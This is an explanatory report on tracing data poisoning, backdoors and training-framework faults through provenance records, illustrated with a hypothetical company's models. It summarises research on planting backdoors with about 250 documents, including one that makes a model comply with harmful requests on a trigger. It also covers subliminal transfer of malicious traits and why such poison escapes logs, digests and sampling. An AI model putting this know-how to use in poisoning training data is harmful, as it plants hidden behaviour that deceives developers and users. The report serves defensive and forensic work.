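Stokes and colleagues recommend digests partly because programs that look for poisoned data use statistics, so they miss some of it and wrongly flag some clean data, whereas a digest either matches or doesn't. In their system, a training program can check each minibatch (the small group of examples it processes at one time) as it loads it, which would catch changes made to the data halfway through a run. They conclude that the system deals with "one class of data poisoning attacks", in which somebody tampers with the data after its publisher has signed it. They built the system as a web service but report no trial against real or simulated attacks.

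Vandendriessche and colleagues also concede that malicious datasets in a valid format "will evade detection" on their training platform. They suggest adding outside audits or AI tools that look for poisoned and biased data.

Digests still help against later tampering, such as an intruder replacing a file on Heron's storage system. It is unclear how much protection remains against an attacker who got in earlier.

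### How 250 documents would look in Heron's record

An attacker who poisons data early doesn't need to control much of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many bad documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. With the backdoor, the model produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, and otherwise worked normally.

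They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each setup with three different random seeds, which gave 72 models.

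They compared the perplexity of the text each model produced with and without the trigger phrase. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and largest models, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have protected large models because 0.1% of a huge dataset is still a lot of data.

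Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

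The 250 documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. Heron planned to train on 419 billion tokens. If an attacker had put 250 documents of the same length into `web-mix-v3`, their share would have been

```
250 × 1,680 / 419,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000001 = 0.0001%
```

or one token in a million. The next table shows how the poison would have affected each part of the record of Heron's full run, using the earlier assumptions of four bytes per token and 1,000 tokens per document.

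| Entry in the record | Effect of the poisoned documents |
|---|---|
| Steps and tokens completed | None, because the schedule fixes both |
| Size of the dataset | 1.7 megabytes more in 1.7 terabytes |
| Share of web pages in the mix | A change of about 0.0001 percentage points |
| Loss log | A rise of less than 0.2% in about 250 of the 100,000 steps |
| Digest of the dataset | Completely different from that of a clean version |

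If Heron rounded the shares in its mix to the nearest tenth of a per cent, each step would represent about 419 million tokens, enough for almost 1,000 such attacks.

The estimate for the loss log assumes that each poisoned document lands in a different step and that the model's error on it is five times the usual level. One document makes up 0.04% of the 4.2 million tokens in a step, so it would raise the step's average error by about 0.16%, which ordinary differences between batches would probably hide.

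Only the digest would change noticeably, and it wouldn't help, because nobody would have a clean copy of `web-mix-v3` to compare it with. A more detailed record wouldn't solve the problem either. An investigator could use a Merkle tree over all 419 million documents to prove that a particular document was included, but would first have to know which document to check.

Reading a sample of the data is no more promising. If somebody at Heron read 10,000 documents chosen at random, the chance of the sample including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones would be about 0.6%. For an even chance, they would have to read almost 1.2 million, and they would also have to recognise the poison.

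Heron's unfinished run would have given it some accidental protection. If the poisoned documents were spread evenly and the run used each document once, the model would have seen only about 50 of them before the job hit its limit. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with twice as many. Finishing the run could therefore have installed the backdoor while otherwise improving the model.

These were simple backdoors in models of no more than 13 billion parameters, and other kinds of attack may need more poisoned documents. But the experiments show that a buyer can't dismiss the risk just because a suspicious source supplied only a tiny share of the data. Training on clean data afterwards weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly it did so varied with how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data. A record that includes the order of the data could therefore help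 investigators judge whether a backdoor is likely to have survived.

### Testing the data one source at a time

The sources named in a record may help find poisoned data even when the record's numbers don't, because an attacker usually controls only some of the sources. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes grouping the training examples by source and testing each group as a whole. Its main example is a network of sensors, where an attacker might take over two of twelve devices. The source could also be a user account, a location or a version of a device's software.

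Their method works as follows when the developer has some examples that are known to be clean:

1. Use the provenance records to sort the remaining examples into groups, one for each source.
2. Train one model on all the groups, and another on all of them except one.
3. Test both models on the clean examples.
4. If leaving out the group improves accuracy, flag its source as suspicious and remove the group for good.
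5. Repeat for the next group.

Testing whole groups can reveal poisoning that testing examples individually would miss, because a hundred poisoned examples from the same device may have a large effect even if each one's effect is too small to measure. Testing by device also takes far fewer training runs, since there are many more examples than devices.

Developers who have no clean examples can adapt the method. They split each source's data at random, train on one half and test on the other. When they leave a source out of the training data, they also leave it out of the test data, so that a poisoned source can't influence its own assessment. Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why this is necessary. When they removed the poisoned examples only from the training data, accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, which made the poison look helpful. When they removed them from the test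 data too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. Without a record of where each example came from, they couldn't have matched each source's training data to its test data.

They tested the version that uses clean examples on support vector machines, which are classifiers much simpler than a language model. They used a two-category artificial dataset and images of the handwritten digits 0 and 4. The table gives the accuracy on the artificial data when each device supplied 50 examples. The second column gives the accuracy of a model trained only on honest data, which is the best any defence could achieve.

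| Devices compromised | Honest data only | No defence | Testing by source | Testing individual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

With two categories, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Testing by source recovered much of the lost accuracy when 30% or 50% of the devices were compromised. With only 10% compromised, it did worse than no defence, presumably because it excluded honest devices. For the handwriting test, the researchers plotted how often the method caught poisoned examples and raised false alarms, but did not publish exact rates.

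The method also needed a lot of clean data. In one experiment with 1,000 training examples, it needed at least 120 clean examples to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to the best possible result. Getting that much clean data is feasible for sensor readings but not for a web crawl.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by much of the same team (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues), presents a method meant to reduce the false alarms. The developer repeatedly measures how much accuracy changes when honest data is added or removed, and flags a source only if its effect is beyond a threshold based on those measurements. When there are many sources, the developer can test each one alongside a random selection of 10 to 20 others, so no single test needs the whole dataset.

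Attackers who control several sources can also use one to hide another. In one of the team's simulations, device A shifted the model's decisions and device B supplied examples that were correct only under the shifted decisions. Removing A then lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looked honest. B still looked suspicious, and the team's remedy is to retest all the other devices whenever one is caught. With many devices this takes a lot of computation, because the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of devices.

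All of these experiments are far smaller than training a language model on the web. If Heron sorted `web-mix-v3` into 1,000 sources and repeated its full 200-hour run once for each source, leaving that source out, its 64 GPUs would be busy for about 23 years. Smaller trial models would reduce this time. The more basic problem is that the method detects sources that make the model less accurate, and a good backdoor doesn't do that until somebody uses the trigger. Heron could add the trigger to its test questions, but only if it already knew what the trigger was.

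### Working backwards from a wrong answer

An attacker who uses a backdoor gives the developer an example of it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one such incident and work back to the training examples responsible. Their method needs the model, all its training data, and the exact input that produced the wrong answer:

1. For each training example, the program estimates how the model's weights would change if the model had learned nothing from it.
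2. It sorts the examples into two groups, so that examples with similar effects are together.
3. It makes the model "unlearn" one group by fine-tuning it to give no particular answer on those examples, while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. It gives the altered model the attacker's input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group was innocent and the program sets it aside.
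5. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't clear any more of them.

The method relies on poisoned examples working as a group. Removing them breaks the backdoor, while removing clean data leaves it intact or makes it slightly stronger. In one test, the model's error on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09 before any unlearning. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned a clean group and rose to 6.91 after the model unlearned the poisoned one.

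Shan and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one collection of software files, using six types of attack. In the table, precision is the share of examples flagged by the method that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that it flagged.

| Dataset | Training examples | Attack | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Trigger added to images | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
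| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | No trigger, correct labels | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | Trigger added to images | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| VGGFace | 2.62 million | Trigger added to images | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Wenger Face | 762 | A real pair of glasses as the trigger | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| EMBER | 600,000 | Malware disguised as safe software | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The times are for one computer with a single GPU. Existing defences that the researchers adapted for this job did well on the simple triggers but badly on harder attacks. One of these defences found none of the poison in the glasses and malware tests. The researchers also tried to fool their own method, for example by making poisoned examples resemble clean ones. These changes lowered precision and recall slightly, but usually weakened the attack much more.

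The first round of the method also shows whether poisoning caused the wrong answer. If the answer changes no matter which group is unlearned, the likely cause is an ordinary mistake or an input designed to confuse a clean model. In tests on both kinds of error, the method never misidentified the cause as poisoning.

These results are much stronger than those from testing data by source, but the trigger attacks on images poisoned a tenth of the training data by default. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, the share was about 60,000 times smaller, and false positives become a serious problem when poison is that rare. Judging by the ImageNet figures, the method wrongly flagged about 1,150 clean images, or one in 1,000. At the same rate, a search through Heron's 419 million documents would flag about 419,000 clean ones to find 250 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues studied classifiers, which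 choose from a fixed set of answers, so the method would also need adapting for a model that writes text.

The method lists the examples suspected of causing the attack but not who supplied them. With a record of each example's source, Heron could drop a dishonest supplier or repair the server where the poison got in. It could also check whether the flagged examples came mostly from one place or were scattered across hundreds of suppliers, as wrongly flagged examples might be.

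Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might stage an incident to frame an innocent supplier. They say that nobody should assign blame without trustworthy provenance data, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone acts on it. They considered tamper-resistant records of training data an unsolved problem. Signed records and digests now solve part of that problem, but a signature on a dataset doesn't prove that each example came from the supplier listed for it.

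Later researchers have extended the idea to settings where the developer can't see the data. In federated learning, many participants train on their own private data and send a central server only their changes to the weights. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from a misclassified input and look for the participants who caused it. Their method is for cases where defences during training have failed, which they found happens when participants have very different data or many participants are malicious. For a hospital network that trains a shared model, the useful record is a list of who contributed to each round. Abomakhleb (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, traces poisoned pictures in centrally stored data by clustering their features.

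### Traits that pass through unrelated-looking data

All these methods assume that the bad examples differ from the good ones in a way that a person or program could eventually notice. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the examples look entirely harmless.

Researchers gave a language model a preference for owls. They then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers, discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls, this "student" named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

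The researchers saw the same effect with other animals, with harmful traits, and when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems. In one experiment the teacher had learned to give malicious advice, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

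The trait mostly failed to pass on when the teacher and student started from different base models. This makes sense if the numbers carry traces of the teacher's particular weights rather than a hidden message about owls. Learning to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the same direction the teacher's had moved, which leads to the same trait if both started from the same point. The researchers also proved a version of this mathematically for a single small training step.

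The OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seemed to be an exception because each could pass traits to the other. An OpenAI developer then told the researchers that both had started from the same weights. A provenance record could have listed this, which nobody could have worked out from the models' names.

Developers can't rely on a content filter to catch this problem, so they need to record which model generated any synthetic data, that generator's base model, and the base of the model they are training.

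Suppose Heron fine-tunes `heron-7b` into a chat assistant and uses it to write 10,000 arithmetic exercises. Heron then fine-tunes another copy of `heron-7b` on the exercises to make a maths tutor. A year later, Heron discovers that the assistant gives dangerous medical advice. Because the exercises contain only arithmetic, someone who inspected them would probably conclude that the tutor was unaffected. But the records would show that the assistant wrote the exercises and that both models came from `heron-7b`, so Heron should test the tutor for the same fault. If Heron had also sold the exercises to a company with an unrelated base model, testing that company's model would be less urgent.

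The experiments fine-tuned students on the output of a single teacher. The effect may be weaker in a large training run, which mixes text from many sources. But recording a generator and two base models takes only a few lines.

### Catching tampering by repeating the cleaning

The case for detailed records is stronger when the attacker works inside the company. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a company that properly records how it cleans its data can detect poisoning by insiders. They don't report a trial, but many cleaning steps are ordinary programs, so the company can rerun them and compare the results.

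For example, the last step in making `web-mix-v3` was a script that removed duplicates and added computer code. Suppose an employee slipped 250 documents into the output just before Heron computed its digest. The signed record would contain the digest of the poisoned dataset, and the usual checks would pass. But the record also lists the script's version, its settings and the digests of its inputs. If an auditor reruns that script on those inputs with the same settings, the result won't contain the extra documents, and its digest won't match. If the record has a digest for each file, the auditor can find the files that differ and compare them line by line.

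This is far easier than looking for 250 unknown documents among 419 million, because the auditor doesn't need to recognise the poison. It works only if Heron kept the inputs and the script always gives the same result. Programs that run on many machines often write documents in a different order each time, so Heron would have to sort the output before hashing it.

An employee could get around the check by changing the script instead. The record would then point to the altered script, and the auditor's copy would reproduce the poison exactly. But a colleague can read the script, and the version history shows who changed it and when. If the poison was already in the web pages that Heron downloaded, repeating the cleaning will reproduce it too. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend cleaning imported data early to reduce that risk, which requires a filter that can detect the poison.

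Auditors can't rerun human work in the same way. People who label examples or rate a model's answers may make mistakes or sabotage the data, so Heron should record which person produced each label. An auditor could then recheck 100 labels from each person, which would usually be enough to distinguish someone who gets 10% wrong from honest workers who get about 2% wrong. A saboteur who mislabels only a few carefully chosen examples would probably escape this check. But once somebody discovers the sabotage, the record shows which other labels came from the same person and which models were trained on them.

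Comparing records can also help find the cause when several models misbehave in the same way. Suppose Heron has 40 datasets, each of its models used ten of them, and three models respond to the same trigger because one dataset was poisoned. If developers chose the datasets more or less at random, each harmless dataset has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all three records. On average, fewer than one of the 39 harmless datasets would do so, and Heron could concentrate on the one or two datasets that appear in all three. The comparison is much less useful for a source such as Wikipedia. Nearly every language model uses it, so finding it in the records of all three faulty models would be only weak evidence that it caused the problem.

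## Finding the models to retrain after a fault in a training framework

Heron usually learns about a fault in a training framework from an outside announcement, and then has to find the affected models. When several of its models misbehave in the same way, Heron instead starts with those models and compares their records to find the cause.

Provenance records show which models a fault could have affected. Google and *SLSA for Models* both expected them to show which models need retraining, but many framework faults never change a model's weights, and those that do often affect only runs with particular settings on particular hardware.

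### The search

Heron can search its records in five steps:

1. Fix the range of faulty versions. If the bad version was available for only a few hours or days, note those dates too.
2. Find every model trained with a version in that range.
3. Add the descendants of those models, following the links between records as in a search for a bad dataset.
4. Put models whose records give no version on a separate list, along with their descendants.
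5. Decide for each model whether to update some software, test the model, restart training from a checkpoint, or retrain.

The first step is easiest for security flaws, because public databases list the affected versions in a form that a program can read. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), for example, names the package as `pkg:pypi/torch` and gives 2.6.0 as the first fixed version. Heron's training record lists `pkg:pypi/torch@2.9.1` as a dependency, so a program can match the package and compare the versions. It has to compare them as version numbers, because 2.10.0 comes before 2.9.1 in alphabetical order.

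Arithmetic faults are often first reported in a blog post or bug report, and somebody has to work out the range of affected versions from the code's history.

The dates when a bad version was available limit when somebody could have installed it, but training may have happened much later. If a Heron engineer built a container image on the one day that a malicious package was available, every run that used the image over the next six months would include the package.

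A model whose record doesn't give the library version may still be affected by the fault. Other fields in the record may show whether it is. For example, a run that finished in March can't have used a version released in June.

### What a container digest adds

If a record lists the framework only as "PyTorch", the model will end up on the separate list every time somebody finds a PyTorch fault. Adding the version solves much of this problem. Investigators can answer more questions with the digest of the container image, because the image holds the framework and everything installed beside it, including the compiler and packages that nobody at Heron chose directly.

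In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) depended on a package with the same name, hosted on PyTorch's own index, but Python's installer, pip, installed the copy on PyPI instead. A list of package names would therefore look the same for a clean installation and a compromised one. PyTorch published the SHA-256 digest of the malicious file, so anyone who had kept an image of the installation could hash the files inside it and look for a match.

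The image digest is useful only if Heron keeps the image or a list of its contents. Two images can contain the same faulty library and have different digests, so nobody can search image digests for a library. The image also doesn't show which GPU and driver the job used, or which packages the training script installed when the job started.

### Searching with GUAC

Companies with hundreds of container images need a tool that connects each one to its contents. GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) does this for ordinary software. Google, Purdue University and the security company Kusari started the project, which now belongs to OpenSSF. GUAC collects software bills of materials from file systems, online storage, and code and image repositories (Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias, 2025, *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available*). It turns them into a graph that links packages, compiled programs and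 container images.

GUAC then adds information from outside services, such as known vulnerabilities, licences and further dependencies. The further dependencies are useful because a bill of materials may leave out indirect dependencies, such as torchtriton for anyone who had installed only PyTorch.

Users can write their own queries or ask GUAC for a patch plan. The plan starts with the faulty package and works outwards through "frontiers", Patel and colleagues' term for the places where somebody could fix the problem. If Heron can't change the package, it looks at the next frontier, such as the programs that use the package. A patch plan works less well for models, because replacing a library in an image doesn't change weights that Heron has already trained with it.

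The June 2025 announcement of GUAC 1.0 covers packages, programs and images but doesn't mention models. A month later, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) on model signing listed GUAC integration as a future plan. The aim was to generate AI bills of materials and inspect machine learning supply chains after an incident.

Heron could still use GUAC for half of the search. It would query GUAC for the images that contain the faulty version, then search its own training records for those images' digests. It would also have to use its own database to follow the links from base models to their descendants.

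### An inventory of eight models

Suppose Heron trains its models with a library called Tern, and Tern's developers announce that versions 3.2 and 3.3 have an error in one calculation. Version 3.4 fixes it. Heron has eight models, including `heron-7b`, which has now completed all 100,000 steps. The compute figures are in GPU-hours, so 64 GPUs running for 200 hours come to 12,800.

| Model | Made from | Tern version | GPU-hours | Search result |
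|---|---|---|---|---|
| `heron-7b` | Random weights | 3.1 | 12,800 | Clear |
| `heron-embed` | Random weights | 3.4 | 2,000 | Clear |
| `heron-3b` | Random weights | 3.2 | 5,000 | Faulty version |
| `heron-code` | Random weights | 3.3 | 8,000 | Faulty version |
| `heron-chat` | `heron-3b` | 3.4 | 240 | Descendant |
| `heron-phone` | `heron-chat`, quantized | None used | 10 | Descendant |
| `heron-review` | `heron-code` | 3.4 | 250 | Descendant |
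| `heron-triage` | Random weights | Not recorded | 3,000 | Unknown |

If Heron keeps the library versions in one database table and the links between models in another, two short queries in SQL, the usual database language, will produce these results:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(model) AS (
    SELECT model FROM libraries
    WHERE name = 'tern' AND version IN ('3.2', '3.3')
  UNION
    SELECT links.model FROM links
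    JOIN affected ON links.parent = affected.model
)
SELECT model FROM affected;

SELECT model FROM libraries
WHERE name = 'tern' AND version IS NULL;
```

The first query finds `heron-3b` and `heron-code`, then adds models made from anything already on the list until none are left. A search by version alone would have missed three of the five models it returns, because Heron fine-tuned two with the corrected library and quantized the third without using Tern. The second query returns `heron-triage`. If other models descended from `heron-triage`, Heron would have to add those too.

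| Decision | GPU-hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain all eight models | 31,300 | None |
| Retrain the five affected models and the unknown one | 16,500 | 14,800 (47%) |
| Retrain only the five affected models | 13,500 | 17,800 (57%) |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the search saves about $44,000 to $53,000. The $9,000 difference is due to one missing version number. Most of the saving comes from `heron-7b`, so the search would have saved much less if Heron had trained that model with version 3.2.

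Now suppose Tern's developers add that the error occurs on only one type of GPU. Heron's records show that `heron-3b` used that type, while `heron-code` and `heron-triage` used another. This clears `heron-code` and its descendant. It also clears `heron-triage`, though nobody knows which version of Tern it used. Heron is left with 5,250 GPU-hours of retraining, a saving of 83%.

### Which faults call for retraining

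Heron should find out what a fault does before running the query, because many faults call for something much cheaper than retraining.

| Fault | What to do first | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in loading model files | Update every machine that loads them | Only if a malicious file ran code during training |
| Malicious package | Remove it, replace any exposed passwords and keys, and check the models | If nobody can show that a model is intact |
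| Wrong arithmetic | Check the run's settings and hardware, then test the model | If the harm matters and there is no clean checkpoint |

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting is supposed to load the numbers in a model file without running any code hidden there. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with this setting on. OSV rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating.

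A query for this flaw would return every model that Heron trained with PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier. Retraining them would waste money, since the flaw affects how PyTorch reads files, not its arithmetic. Heron needs to install version 2.6.0 or later on every machine that loads models. Some of those machines only run finished models, so they may not appear in any training record.

Heron can still use the training records to find jobs that ran on a vulnerable version and started from somebody else's model. If one of those models later turns out to contain malicious code, Heron should treat the job that started from it as compromised.

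### Malicious packages

Attackers have got malicious code into several packages that machine learning developers use:

| Package | Bad versions | When they were available | What the code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly builds for Linux, installed with pip | Those with the false torchtriton | 25–30 December 2022 | Stole files and system details |
| Ultralytics, used for image recognition | 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | At times between 4 and 7 December 2024 | Mined cryptocurrency |
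| LiteLLM, which connects software to AI models | 1.107.0 | About two hours on 21 October 2026 | Stole passwords and keys, and installed tools for remote control |

The time of day can matter in a search. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 was on PyPI from 20:51 UTC on 4 December until 09:15 the next morning. If an engineer built an image at midnight that night and requested the latest version instead of pinning an exact one, the image probably contains 8.3.41.

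Heron also has to know what made the malicious code run. The false torchtriton ran only if a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so Heron could clear some runs by reading their training code. The malicious LiteLLM release was harder to rule out. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack through Python's startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026) explains that the malware ran in any Python process on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. A training job could have run it just because the package was in the same image.

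Stealing keys or mining cryptocurrency doesn't by itself change a model's weights. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identifies the Ultralytics code as XMRig, a common mining program. A miner could slow a training job enough for it to hit its time limit early, so Heron should check the step count. The greater risk is that malicious code in a training environment can usually alter anything the training script can. The fake torchtriton also copied files from the folder that holds a user's login keys, which could have let the thief return and alter stored models.

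The right integrity check depends on when Heron made the model. If the model existed before the attack, Heron can compare it with the digest in the model's signed record, which takes seconds or minutes.

That check doesn't work for a model that Heron finished while the malicious code was running, because the code could have changed the weights before the platform computed the digest. Heron would have to take a checkpoint from before the attack, repeat the later steps in a clean environment, and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The comparison has to include the last steps, since an attacker might alter the weights only once, just before the job saves them. Retraining would be simpler for a short fine-tuning job.

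Provenance has helped investigators trace one of these attacks to its source. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how signed records showed that the first bad Ultralytics releases had come through the project's normal publishing process, which meant that the attacker had got into either the source code or the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with temporary files that the build reused. The later releases had no such records and no matching changes in the source code, because the attacker had published them directly with an old access token.

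The LiteLLM attack shows why a signature isn't enough. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub access tokens to push malicious packages to PyPI and Docker, a source of ready-made container images. According to Neely's summary of the maintainers' report, the attackers pointed the official release system at a lookalike repository, and the system built, signed and published the result. A user who checked only the signature would have accepted the release. If the release's provenance named the lookalike as its source, comparing that with the expected repository might have exposed the attack.

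Ten days after the attack, Neely wrote that nobody knew how many systems had installed the bad version. After this attack and the two earlier ones, no company appears to have said publicly that it used training records to find models made in an affected environment.

### The gradient accumulation error

Arithmetic faults come closest to what Google had in mind, because they can change a model's weights directly. One such fault affected gradient accumulation, which developers use when a batch is too large for the GPU's memory. The GPU processes the batch in several smaller pieces, adds up the gradients, and then updates the weights once. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of splitting a batch of 32 examples into four pieces of eight.

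The result should match processing the whole batch at once, but many training libraries calculated the loss incorrectly. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that its Transformers library averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. The library should have added up the loss for every token in the batch and divided by the total number of tokens.

Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2:

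```
correct:  (10 × 3 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.1
faulty:   (3 + 2) / 2             = 2.5
```

In the faulty version, each token in the short piece influences the weights nine times as much as each token in the long one. If every piece has the same number of tokens, the two calculations give the same result.

Daniel and Michael (2024), who make the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, say in *Bugs in LLM Training* that the error harms everyone's training, from the first run to fine-tuning. That seems too broad. The error would not have affected Heron's main training run, which used sequences of exactly 4,096 tokens, but it would affect a run that fine-tuned the model on clinical notes of different lengths.

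They also present a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but it assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, regardless of length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be lower. If the short piece above had an average loss of 2 and the long one 3, the correct loss would be 2.9 and the faulty one still 2.5. In their training runs, however, more accumulation always gave a higher loss.

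To measure the effect on the weights, Daniel and Michael fine-tuned the same model several times with a total batch size of 16, and split the batches into a different number of pieces each time. They compared the resulting weights with those from a run that processed each batch whole. The distance was 0.0196 to 0.0286, and it grew with the number of pieces. Rounding alone accounted for about 0.0068, so the fault moved the weights roughly three to four times as far as rounding did. These distances don't show whether the models got worse at any task.

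muellerzr (2024), in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, reproduced the error on a model with 135 million parameters. The faulty and correct losses were close but not equal, and after the fix they agreed to about five decimal places. muellerzr also points out that the same thing happens when developers divide a batch among several GPUs, because each GPU knows only how many tokens it has processed itself. For an exact result, the GPUs have to share their counts at every step, which takes extra time. muellerzr found that the results were very close even without this step and left the choice to users.

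The fault's date and version range are hard to state exactly. Daniel and Michael credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again in October 2024. Hugging Face then fixed its most popular models and left the others for the next release. It also told users to install the corrected code from its development branch, so a record from that week needs the exact commit as well as a version number.

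The boundary probably lies between versions 4.45.2 and 4.46.0. When laurb (2024) asked about the new token count in a forum thread, another user recommended going back to 4.45.2 to avoid an error. muellerzr ran the corrected code with 4.46.0. But in May 2026, the library's developers corrected the count again in transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, because it had been too high for some language models, so a search for every run with a miscounted loss would have to cover later versions too.

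To decide whether this error affected a model, Heron needs several facts besides the version:

- the number of pieces in each batch and the number of GPUs
- whether the examples varied in length
- the type of model
- whether the developer had replaced the library's standard loss calculation

Most of these would be in the configuration file, so Heron can't narrow the search unless somebody kept it.

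### Weights that stopped updating on Apple computers

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes a fault that affected far fewer models but damaged them much more. She was training a small two-layer network on a MacBook, and its loss stopped improving much too early. She spent days adjusting hyperparameters and rewriting her loss function before she looked at the weights. The second layer was learning normally, but the first had not changed since training began.

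Here is what went wrong:

1. Her code created the first layer by flipping the rows and columns of the second. PyTorch kept the flipped numbers in an unusual order in memory.
2. The optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages for each weight, and these inherited the same order.
3. On Apple GPUs, one of Adam's operations couldn't write to memory in that order. PyTorch made a temporary copy, put the new averages there and never copied them back, so they stayed at zero.
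4. Adam divides by a number based on these averages, so the zeros should have caused gigantic changes to the weights. But the operation that applies the changes had the same fault, so the weights didn't move at all.

The second failure hid the first. Without it, training would have gone so badly wrong that anyone would have noticed. PyTorch gave no error message.

A search for models with this fault has to find runs that combined a PyTorch version before 2.4, an Apple GPU, an older version of macOS, the Adam optimizer, and weights stored in an unusual memory order. The layer learned normally when Simon switched to the CPU, used a simpler optimizer, or stored the weights in the usual order. A search by PyTorch version alone would return a huge number of models trained on NVIDIA GPUs that never had the fault.

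Most of the five facts fit easily into a training record, but nobody would think to record the memory order of each layer. An investigator would have to find it in the training code, so the record needs to include the exact commit of that code.

Models trained with the fixed version or a later one may also be affected. PyTorch 2.4 corrected the two operations that Adam uses, but Simon found the same fault in operations that fill memory with random numbers. As of PyTorch 2.10, those operations still failed on macOS versions before 15.

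She had trained the same kind of network successfully a few months earlier, but couldn't work out exactly which code and library versions she had used. With a container digest and a commit from one of those runs, she could have compared the old setup with the new one instead of diagnosing the problem from its symptoms.

Even recording the brand of chip may not be enough to find the affected models. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1* reports that an audio program's model began giving wrong results on Apple's M1 chip after a system update, while the same model and code worked on the M2 and later chips. This fault occurs when running a finished model, so retraining wouldn't help. A single defective chip can also make mistakes without crashing, and Heron would need the serial numbers of the machines used in each run to find the affected models.

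### Restarting from a checkpoint

If a fault entered partway through training, Heron may have to repeat only the part after it. Suppose `heron-3b` was 60% of the way through its run when the job crashed, and an engineer upgraded Tern from 3.1 to 3.2 before restarting it. If each restart has its own record, Heron can find the last checkpoint saved under 3.1, before the fault. Retraining from that checkpoint would take 2,000 GPU-hours, instead of 5,000 for the whole run.

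Heron would then fine-tune `heron-chat` again from the corrected model and quantize the result to make a new `heron-phone`, in that order because each model needs a corrected parent. Including the restart, the repair takes 2,250 GPU-hours, or 7% of the GPU-hours needed to retrain all eight models.

This works only if Heron kept the full checkpoint. After an attack, Heron also has to check the checkpoint's signature and confirm that the job saved it before the bad package arrived. The latest checkpoint is often the wrong choice. In Simon's case, every checkpoint after the start would have contained the frozen layer and the incorrect averages.

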